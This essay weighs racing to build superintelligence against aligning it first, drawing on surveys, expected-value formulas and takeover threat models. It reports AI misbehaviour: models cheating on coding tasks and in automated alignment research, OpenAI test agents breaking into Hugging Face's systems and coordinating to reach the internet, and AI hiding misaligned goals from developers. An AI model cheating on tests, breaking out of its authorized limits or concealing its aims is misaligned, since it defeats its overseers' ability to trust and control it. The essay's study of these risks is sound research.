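People who avoid the alignment problem by not building superintelligence might still get many of its benefits. Carlsmith thinks that large numbers of fast AI systems only somewhat smarter than humans could provide much of what people want from superintelligence, probably with less danger. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* likewise proposes to keep AI as a human tool by closing off uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence while developing many other forms. Nations would then have something valuable to divide, even though nobody had solved alignment.

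Solving alignment also doesn't require building an AI with perfect values. Yudkowsky describes two approaches and thinks both are extremely hard. Developers could build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and let it run the future without further correction. Or they could build one that doesn't share all our values but still accepts correction and doesn't seize power. Carlsmith's definition requires only a superintelligence that people control and that does useful work for them. They wouldn't have to be willing to hand civilization over to it.

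Avoiding the problem works only for as long as people keep avoiding it, however. Carlsmith notes that humanity is avoiding it now simply because nobody has built these agents yet. If someone does, people will have to handle the problem or suffer the consequences. The defensible version of the alignment-first argument is therefore that nobody should build a superintelligence that could overpower humanity unless there is good reason to think it won't. This is a strong objection to rushing to build superintelligence, but it allows for good futures in which superintelligence comes much later.

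### What alignment leaves unsettled

Soares can be nearly certain that alignment would lead to utopia because he uses "alignment" to mean successfully aiming AI at what people would ideally want. One reader complained that this nearly makes the good outcome true by definition. Another halved Soares's odds of utopia, fearing that many people would each have an aligned system and use it for short-sighted ends.

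Most practical work on alignment aims only to make AI do the tasks its users set without causing a disaster. Companies can collect examples of good answers to programming questions much more easily than examples of a just society, and customers pay for the answers. An AI aligned in this way may serve a tyrant well. *Alignment to Evil* points out that whoever solves alignment can choose a superintelligence's goals, and that it can achieve very specific ones. The researcher Tom Davidson has argued that takeover by a small group of humans might be worse than AI takeover.

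This ambiguity explains much of the disagreement about whether it matters who wins. If alignment means that the AI pursues what all of humanity would want on reflection, it matters little who wins. If it means that the AI obeys its operator, who wins may matter more than anything else. Someone who promises utopia based on the first meaning can't then use the second to describe what the laboratories are about to achieve.

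People might also lose control without a tyrant taking over or an AI rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to take part. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to keep people content. Each government or firm may have good reasons to hand over more decisions to AI, since those that refuse fall behind. Ordinary people could end up with almost no influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

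People with superhuman advisers would probably see this coming, but that wouldn't be enough to prevent it if each country feared that its rivals would gain by delegating faster. People would also need an agreement between countries, or institutions strong enough to guarantee them a say when nobody needs their labour.

### Necessity and priority

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should prepare now for challenges besides alignment, including AI-enabled autocracies, new weapons of mass destruction and races to grab resources in space, and that they can't always leave these to future AI systems. One critic replied that the risk of AI takeover far outweighs these other problems, because most of them arise only if humans are still in control.

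The critic is right about the assumption, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Forethought's distinction between Surviving and Flourishing applies here too. If M, the value of a misaligned future, is 0, the expected value of a future with superintelligence is P × V, where P is the probability that it is aligned and V is the average value of the future if it is. The product is 0 if either factor is 0, so alignment is strictly necessary for a good outcome, but it is just as necessary that an aligned future have value.

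If P is 0.8 and V is 0.5, the expected value is 0.40. Raising P to 0.88 or V to 0.55 would increase it to 0.44. Improving either factor by the same proportion does equal good, so it's better to work on whichever is easier to improve by that proportion.

Raising the smaller factor by a given amount increases the product more than raising the larger one by the same amount. If P is 0.2 and V is 0.6, another percentage point of P adds 0.006, while another point of V adds only 0.002. If P is 0.9 and V is 0.3, another point of V adds three times as much as another point of P. This explains much of the disagreement between people who say "alignment first" and people who worry about autocracy. Soares is pessimistic about humanity's odds, and on his estimates hardly anything is as valuable as raising P. Someone who thinks that alignment will probably go well, but that the winner will probably misuse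 it, should conclude from the same formula that raising V matters more.

So needing alignment for any good outcome doesn't by itself rule out accepting a lower P for a higher V, the trade in the break-even formula.

If V is negative, because a cruel regime is likely to win and keep power, raising P makes the expected outcome worse. Alignment is necessary for the best futures, but a regime that wanted to inflict suffering forever would also need it. Someone who puts *r* far below 0 and thinks the rival is well ahead therefore can't assume that every advance in alignment is good.

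### Reasons to work on alignment first

A low P favours alignment, and so does the fact that failure may be permanent. Once misaligned systems have overpowered humanity, no later government can repair the mistake. Yudkowsky and his allies conclude that developers have to align the first superintelligence on the first try. Their critics reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that engineers routinely learn about complicated systems by testing them. Tests on weaker systems may well give warning, but the warning helps only if developers have time to act on it.

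A poor division of power among humans may be easier to repair. Later generations could reform a bad government, and nations could exchange territory or agree on rules that protect everyone's citizens. A rival that controls half the galaxies has little reason to give them up for nothing, but it might forbid cruelty there in exchange for something it values more. Suppose that *r* in the earlier illustration starts at 0 but has an even chance of rising to 0.5 through later reform or negotiation. The expected value of *r* is then 0.25, and the break-even added risk falls from 40 percentage points to about 29.

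This advantage disappears if the division becomes permanent when someone builds superintelligence. The first winner might use an obedient system to prevent any revision, and a bad division would then be as permanent as AI takeover, though not necessarily as bad. People who want to solve alignment first and settle the shares afterwards therefore need some assurance that the shares will still be open to change. Without that assurance, a state that fears its rival has reason to fight over the division now.

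## How much risk haste adds

A state that rushes to secure a larger share of the future needs an estimate of *d*, the risk of AI takeover that its haste adds. Most published estimates give only the total risk. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent might think it is the same at any speed of development, in which case *d* is zero. Or she might have averaged 10 per cent for careful development and 40 per cent for a rush, in which case *d* is 30 percentage points.

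### Estimates from surveys and individuals

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assume the perspective of people who already fear existential risk.

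In a smaller poll from October 2026, the trade publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AI that improves itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible. These answers are not probabilities, and the question didn't compare faster development with slower.

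Individual researchers also tend to estimate total risk, and their estimates cover different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance things would go "really, really badly", according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* His estimate could include disasters in which people misuse AI that obeys them.

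In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares calls extinction the most likely outcome, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute replies that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of takeover are overblown and that centralized control of AI is the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

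The nearest thing to a published estimate of *d* comes from a panel of AI experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. It asked them for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years. They answered once on the assumption that AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and once on the assumption that it progresses rapidly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

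| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | about 0.9 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

Putting the 8 points straight into the break-even formula would be a mistake, because they compare a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. A state considering a six-month pause just before superintelligence is choosing between two versions of the rapid scenario, and the risk in these probably differs by less than 8 points. The question also leaves out any takeover that spares nine tenths of humanity, but includes disasters that AI causes without taking control.

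A better survey would ask the same people about two courses of action. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close. For each kind of harm, 272 experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, and they did this for two scenarios. One scenario assumed that governments and organizations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. But the survey covered only five years, and a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so its results concern harms much milder than AI takeover.

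### How a shorter schedule could raise risk

When an aircraft crashes, engineers can find the fault and correct it in later aircraft. In an interview recorded in July 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains why he doesn't expect this to work for superintelligence. An AI system that understands its situation might realize that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needs to. Until then, developers would see no failure to correct. Developers who hurry have less time to look for hidden failures.

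Safety measures can also slow development directly. An aligned system may need a longer training run or more computing power than a misaligned one with the same abilities. Kokotajlo thinks that developers moving as fast as possible probably can't align a superintelligence at all.

He also expects that developers will have to stop several times, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Each restart might take only a few months, but the delays add up. A developer with a rival close behind has a strong reason to patch the existing system instead.

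Developers in a hurry will also want AI systems to do the safety research, since people are slow. The usual plan is for each generation of AI to work with human researchers to figure out how to align the next and estimate whether it is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could go badly wrong even if none of the AI systems tries to sabotage the work.

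Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge. Anyone can check whether a program runs, but it is much harder to judge whether a system that behaves well in a hundred tests will behave well once it has real power. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time.

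Combining the results is difficult too. If three independent checks each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. But if copies of the same AI system designed all three and share a blind spot, the chance could be close to one in ten. A developer who assumes these checks are independent will be far too confident, even if each result is correct.

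According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who helped to write the paper, thinks the leading companies' broadly similar plans could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

### Whether a few months would help

Kokotajlo thinks it is obvious that aligning a mind smarter than its makers will take more than three months, and probably more than a year. If only humans did the research, he thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough. But a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might plausibly do it in a few years if they were themselves aligned.

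This is a better argument for a long delay than for a short one. Suppose, to simplify, that takeover happens only if alignment needs more time than developers give it. Then *d* is the probability that the time needed falls between what the hasty option allows and what the cautious option allows. These are invented probabilities:

| Time that alignment needs (illustration) | Probability |
|---|---|
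| Up to 3 months | 40% |
| 3 to 9 months | 10% |
| 9 months to 10 years | 30% |
| More than 10 years | 20% |

If haste leaves three months for the work and a six-month pause extends this to nine, *d* is 10 percentage points. If the cautious option allows ten years, *d* is 40. Someone who is sure that alignment is easy should expect six more months to reduce the risk very little. So should someone who is sure that it will take generations, even though they think the total risk is enormous. A short pause is most valuable to people who think the problem is hard but close to being solved.

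Kokotajlo is unusual in estimating the risk both with and without a slowdown. He thinks it more likely than not that AI systems would turn on us under current conditions. If the United States and China agreed to slow down for about a decade, he would still expect roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. The gap of at least 35 percentage points reflects a decade's delay by both countries, along with many other safeguards, so it can't be used to estimate how much one country would reduce the risk by pausing alone for six months.

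### AI systems as alignment researchers

The best recent evidence that alignment might keep pace comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in other AI systems, including deception, agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, and compliance with disguised requests for harmful help.

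For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research and the others' results, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored each method and disqualified any that made the model noticeably less capable. Chen and colleagues withheld one test from the agents to check whether the improvement was general.

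The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten faults, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. On the seven faults the researchers chose, the agents overtook the best human proposal after about six hours on average. The contest favored the agents, because they could revise their ideas and the humans could not, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

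In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Developers would need to do something similar on the way to superintelligence, with each generation of models helping to align a more capable one.

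Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, but not the concealed misalignment that worries Kokotajlo or the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Their monitor also detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by agents that resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may advance more slowly than capability, because some serious faults might appear only in work that lasts for days, which makes them slow to test for.

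AI systems are speeding up research on capability as well, though estimates differ on how much. The research group METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that progress there, as measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI's own researchers found only a small increase on a similar measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports both results and notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. If the higher figure is right, three months of development now brings as much new capability as six months used to, and people have half as long to examine it.

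Automated researchers could therefore make *d* smaller or larger. If they can align each new model as quickly as other agents can build it, haste adds little risk. If they need a few more months than a rush would allow, a short pause reduces risk far more than it would with human researchers alone.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The L.A. Times reports that there were 700 of them. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, says hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. It also says the researchers running the test didn't know about the breach as it happened. Mother Jones cites the attack as a prominent example of models prioritizing a good score over what their designers wanted.

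The breach shows that a leading developer can lose track of what its systems are doing, and that many agents can cooperate in something nobody asked them to do. It doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting power, or that a superintelligence would. People discovered the breach and responded to it, but they might not be able to do that with a system far more capable than themselves. We can't learn anything about *d* from the breach without knowing whether a few more months of preparation would have prevented it.

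In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is some evidence that a company will stop when a test reveals a problem, at least if stopping only delays a product. A government would be under much greater pressure to continue if it thought a pause might mean losing a large part of the future.

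The same month, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests). That is reassuring about Opus 5.5, but a superintelligence would have abilities and opportunities that Opus 5.5 lacks. An adviser who takes the rating as evidence that haste is safe assumes that the next several generations of models will resemble this one, and that developers will still be able to tell if they don't.

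### How delay could add risk

Pausing can be dangerous if the pause collapses. Factories go on making chips while developers hold back, so a race that resumes after several years would start with more computing power. Kokotajlo thinks there could be ten or even a hundred times as much, and that progress would then be faster than if nobody had paused. He proposes that if the agreement broke down, the parties would destroy the data centres they had built since making it. The extra chips would matter much less after a pause of six months.

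Delay may also allow a less careful developer to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that haste gives the United States an 80 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, with a 15 per cent risk of takeover if it does. A pause would cut that risk to 8 per cent but reduce the chance of being first to 60 per cent. If the risk from a Chinese system is 25 per cent either way, the total risk is 17 per cent with haste and about 15 per cent with a pause. The pause reduces the risk from the American system by 7 points, but *d* is only about 2 points. If the risk from the Chinese system were above 36 per cent, *d* would be negative and haste would be safer.

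Those numbers assume that China keeps progressing at the same pace while the United States pauses. Kokotajlo disagrees because he thinks Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. The comparison also depends on the rival being less careful, and an adviser should have evidence for this beyond her dislike of its government.

Finally, a catastrophe that AI doesn't cause could happen during a delay. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gives a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance of one caused by AI. Subtracting one median from the other is crude, but it suggests a risk of about 5 per cent from all other causes over about 74 years. At a constant rate, that is about 0.03 percentage points over a six-month delay and 0.7 over a ten-year delay. A superintelligence might not prevent all of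 these catastrophes, and humanity could recover from many of them. Because they are not AI takeovers, the formula should count them as a small reduction in V₀, the worth of the future under the cautious option, rather than in *d*.

### Stating *d* as a range

An adviser who asks experts for *d* should ask each of them the same question about each option, keeping the outcome and the period the same. In a similar pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", or highly accurate amateur forecasters, to predict how AI would affect society if it got particular results on certain tests of its abilities.

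She can then break each answer into parts: how likely each side is to build superintelligence first, and how risky its system would be. For the six-month American pause, she might choose these invented figures:

| Illustration | Low end: haste | Low end: caution | High end: haste | High end: caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States is first | 80% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Risk from the American system | 6% | 4% | 30% | 12% |
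| Risk from the Chinese system | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Total risk of takeover | 8.8% | 10.4% | 30% | 16.5% |

The low end of the range, about −2 points, assumes that automated researchers can keep up with new models, so six more months of study would reveal little, while a careless rival would use the pause to gain ground. The high end, about 14 points, assumes that rushed developers miss serious faults they would often have found with six more months of study, and that the rival would gain little from the pause because it depends on American progress.

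Looking for evidence about the assumptions behind the low and high estimates is more useful than averaging them, which would hide the disagreement. For instance, a separate team could spend six months examining a model that has already passed a quick safety review. If the team keeps finding dangerous faults, the low estimates become less plausible.

In the earlier illustration, where haste was certain to raise the state's share from 50 to 90 per cent, the break-even risk was about 7 points for someone who put *r* at 0.8. That is inside the range, so her decision depends on which assumptions she believes. For someone who put *r* at 0, meaning that a future under the rival is worth nothing, the break-even risk was 40 points, well above the high end. But if the cautious option is a decade-long joint slowdown and Kokotajlo's figures are right, *d* is at least 35 points, and haste would be close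 to not worth the risk even for that person.

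## What a larger share is worth, and how bad a rival's rule would be

The earlier illustrations assumed that twice the resources are worth twice as much. That is reasonable for someone who wants the universe to contain as many happy lives as possible, but most people gain less from each addition to their own resources. A family that can already have any house, doctor or education it likes gains little from owning a second galaxy. If the same is true of nations, a modest share of a vast future would give their people nearly everything they want, and only a small added risk would be worth taking for more.

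*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) estimates how soon abundance might reach that point. Giving everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would take 5 per cent of world output once the economy had grown to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size (about six doublings). In an economy a million times its 2017 size, the same income would take a few millionths of output.

They expect power to have diminishing returns too. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. The expected number of lives controlled is one either way, so people who choose certainty value control over the first life more than they value control over each of the other nine, on average.

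### Half the future or all of it

A logarithmic scale is a simple way to represent diminishing returns. Suppose that each tenfold increase in a nation's resources adds one point of value, that its resources today count 0, and that the whole future holds a million times as much. The whole future is then worth 6 points and half of it is worth 5.7. If *p*, the risk of AI takeover under the cautious option, is 10 per cent, the break-even formula gives these added risks:

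| Change in the nation's share (illustration) | Takeover counts 0 | Takeover counts −6 |
|---|---|---|
| From half to all | about 4.5 percentage points | about 2.3 |
| From 1% to half | about 27 | about 13 |
| From a millionth (today's level) to half | 90 | about 44 |

If value were proportional to resources, going from half of the future to all of it would justify 45 percentage points of added takeover risk, rather than 4.5. Even 4.5 is probably too high, because it is based on giving takeover a value of 0, which makes it no worse than staying at today's standard of living. A value of −6 would put takeover as far below today's standard as having the whole future is above it.

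If value is measured on a logarithmic scale, shares matter less the larger the future is. If the future held a trillion times today's resources, going from half to all of it would be worth only about 2.3 points, even if a takeover were valued at 0. The billions of galaxies at stake are therefore a reason for anyone with ordinary wants to settle for half, although people who mention them usually mean to show that the race is worth winning.

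The bottom row shows which nations have reason to gamble. A nation that expects to get nothing beyond what it has today would gain enormously from a real share, while a front-runner already sure of half would gain little from the rest. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might not matter much whether an extremely rich state gives 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of its output in foreign aid, as long as it gives something.

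### How the value of money limits the acceptable risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk economic growth could justify. In his models, either everybody gets richer or everybody dies, so nobody's share changes. But a nation that enlarges its share is also accepting more risk in exchange for more resources, so the models are a useful check on the figures above.

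In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. For the average American, a year of life is now worth about $250,000 and a year of consumption about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. The ratio rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

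How fast the ratio rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, value is logarithmic, and the ratio reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent rather than 1, people should stop at a ratio of five, so Americans should never start. Jones made up both annual risks to show how sensitive the answer is.

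His second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking for each of three possible rewards.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
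| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent. The value a person can get from a year's consumption then has a limit, and the average American already gets six sevenths of it. Longer lives justify much more risk because they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. But a nation with half the galaxies could presumably cure its citizens' diseases as well as a nation with all of them, so the prospect of longer lives gives it little reason to fight for the other half, unless the winner meant to keep the treatments for itself.

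Jones's assumptions also give a less arbitrary value for dying in the example where a nation goes from half the future to all of it. With logarithmic value, and life today worth six years of consumption, the break-even risk is about 3.1 percentage points. If γ is 2, it is about one in eight million. Both figures are wild extrapolations, since nobody has observed how people a million times richer than Americans trade money against their lives. But under either one, ordinary self-interest can't justify a large gamble by a nation that already expects half.

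Jones leaves out some considerations that would make people more cautious. Delay might give safety research time to lower the risk, and many people think a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though his models treat the two alike. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, caring more about distant generations also lowers the acceptable risk, and for people who don't discount the future at all, no extinction risk is worth taking, even for infinite consumption.

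### Why a nation might still want more

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes moral views on which value rises without limit, in proportion to the resources put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view even an ideal civilization that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Someone may have both an ideal like this and ordinary wants. Suppose she gives nine tenths of the weight to the logarithmic scale and one tenth to an ideal on which every galaxy counts equally, and she counts takeover as 0. Going from half to all is then worth about 8.6 points of added risk, nearly twice the original 4.5. This assumes that the rival's half contributes nothing to her ideal. If she wants happy lives wherever they are, and the rival would produce 80 per cent as many of them per galaxy, the figure falls to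 about 5. An insatiable ideal is therefore a reason to want a larger national share only to the extent that the rival would use its resources worse.

Views of this kind also lead to a conclusion that few governments would accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a guaranteed utopia within the solar system, with a hundred billion people who are free, safe and wonderfully happy. Someone who thinks a future's value is strictly proportional to its resources would give this up for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future across the galaxies, with extinction otherwise. Putting an upper limit on value avoids this conclusion only if the limit applies to what humanity adds. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilizations, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that its value is again nearly proportional to humanity's resources.

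Status is another want that abundance can't satisfy. People who want their nation to be first are no happier with half of a trillion galaxies than with half of ten. But only one nation can be first, so if we count both nations' pride, changing which one is first adds little value overall.

A better argument for a larger share is security. A nation with a tenth of the future may keep it only as long as the nation with nine tenths allows. On the logarithmic scale, a secure half is worth 5.7 points and a secure tenth is worth 5. If there is an even chance that the stronger power will later reduce the smaller one to today's level, the tenth is worth only 2.5. The insecurity takes away 2.5 points, more than three times the 0.7 lost by having a tenth instead of a half. A nation in this position should care most about whether it can keep what it has, and a larger share is only one way to ensure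 that.

Abundance also doesn't provide everything people want from government. Bostrom and colleagues say that a small fraction of a vast economy could satisfy many values at once, but they mean values that people would oppose only because of the cost. In such an economy, a ruler who cared even slightly about his subjects could afford to feed, house and heal them all. But rulers don't ban opposition parties or religions to save money, so they may keep banning them however rich they become. Even if there were enough resources to make people comfortable under a rival, we would need to know the rival's values to judge how free they would be.

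### Whether human values would converge

Some people think these differences in values would disappear with time, because superintelligent advice and long reflection might lead everyone to agree about what is good and want to bring it about. A rival's future would then be nearly as good as one's own, and *r* would be close to 1. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines this idea and observes that it would make even a global dictatorship fairly promising, since the dictator would eventually work out what is valuable and pursue it. A surprising number of people who read earlier drafts believed this.

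People's present agreement about values is weak evidence that their values will converge. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but largely because these help people get whatever else they want. With advanced technology, someone who thinks that only pleasant experience matters might design a life of unvarying bliss, which someone who values achievement and friendship would see as almost empty. People also conform because others penalize dissent, a pressure that a ruler with absolute power would not face. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the American government, after its president reported a divine revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

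People have done very little moral reflection so far, so even if their values are similar now, they may diverge with more reflection. Forethought compares them to two people who start together and each walk ten metres in any direction. The two are bound to be close to each other, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could resolve some disputes by correcting mistakes about facts and logic. But they couldn't make people who begin with different ideals end with the same ones, or make a ruler act on advice he dislikes.

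In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls convergence among human values a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that an AI with slightly wrong goals would make the universe worthless if it pursued them hard enough. Carlsmith points out that this argument doesn't limit which differences in values matter. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. But with complete control of the galaxies, the classical utilitarian would fill them with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might prefer them empty.

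Taken to its limit, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, and perhaps not even themselves next year. Carlsmith explores this position but doesn't endorse it. He thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than an AI that wanted only paperclips. He also notes that people often apply the argument selectively. If human wants level off, leaving room for more generous aims, an AI's wants might level off too. An adviser who thinks small differences in values would ruin a future controlled by foreigners should therefore be at least as pessimistic about a misaligned AI, whose values may differ much more.

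I think the bigger mistake is to assume that people disagree about values only across national lines. The scale for *r* compares the rival's future with the one that one's own side would actually produce. MacAskill's own estimate in *Convergence and Compromise* is that a future without an early catastrophe would achieve, on average, only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could. If one's own government would achieve 8 per cent and the rival's 6 per cent, *r* is 0.75, even though both fall far short. Citizens who disagree with their own leaders about pleasure, religion, animals or digital minds can't assume that those leaders' victory would advance their values.

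### A human dictator compared with a misaligned AI

The most serious argument for a very low *r* is the possibility of permanent dictatorship. A dictator who used obedient AI to make his rule permanent would leave everyone else with as little say as they would have after an AI takeover, although he might use that control differently than the AI would.

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from them when nobody is watching. AI developers can choose what to reward and can monitor an AI's behaviour, and to some extent its reasoning, much more closely than any society monitors its citizens. Davidson finds current AI systems kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and he expects future ones to be better than humans by human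 moral standards, though he is very uncertain.

However, an AI that seized power would not be typical, because its takeover would be evidence that its training had failed. Since AI values could vary more widely than human ones, the failure might be extreme. Davidson thinks this should make people only moderately more worried about AI. In his view, whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its willingness to cooperate and accept correction, and less on what it ultimately wants. Developers might therefore fail to make an AI obedient but still make it care about human welfare.

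Davidson expects a human who seized control of the world to be unusually self-obsessed, callous and manipulative. Many people are cruel because it gets them something, so a dictator with nothing left to fear might treat people better. But some people enjoy cruelty or want revenge. Davidson thinks these motives are much less likely in an AI, even one with strange goals, because developers would have no reason to train it to have them.

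Finally, Davidson thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, for example in handling threats from other powerful agents. An AI able to take over the world would probably be smart enough to avoid such mistakes. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument, since a dictator with obedient superintelligence could ask it for advice, as Davidson himself says.

Overall, he is "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover". He calls the piece a rough research note and gives a strong reason to doubt this view. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks such as programming and research, with rewards for speed and success, and only a little from training meant to make them kind. An AI like that might waste most of the future without being cruel to anyone.

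One commenter on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thinks Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because whatever makes AI takeover more likely also makes the AI's values worse if it does take over. Another denies that a misaligned AI's goals would be recognizably human. For example, one system trained to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. People can usually work out what went wrong in such simple cases, but they may not be able to do so in a far more complicated system.

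Events in 2026 have made Davidson's starting point less secure. He wrote in January 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. The break-in suggests that an AI's good behaviour in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do when it is working towards a score, though it doesn't show that those agents had cruel or inhuman values.

We know much more about what humans want. Most people like friendship, pleasure, games and love, and even tyrants usually want something from other people, if only admiration or fear. One of Davidson's critics therefore expects a human ruler to keep humanity alive, which would preserve some chance of a better regime later. A commenter on the other side replies that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed them, and that someone like Hitler might kill more than 95 per cent of humanity if he had AI to replace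 soldiers, workers and even companions. No human has had that kind of power, so we can't settle the question from history.

I think these replies show that human takeover is the better prospect on average, but they don't rule out the worst cases. An AI indifferent to people would probably leave a universe nearly empty of value. A human dictator could leave something much better, because human wants are familiar and some dictators would be generous with resources they had no use for. But he might also want particular people to suffer, and the result could then be much worse than a nearly empty universe. The average for human rule therefore depends heavily on how likely a sadist is to win and how much suffering he would cause.

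### A rival state and a single ruler

Davidson's argument is about one person or a small group taking over the world, and it doesn't apply directly to a rival state. A country can win a technological race even if most of its officials and citizens don't want to take over the world, whereas someone who seizes the world has shown that he is willing to. A state also has factions, laws and successors, and its leaders usually need many people to cooperate.

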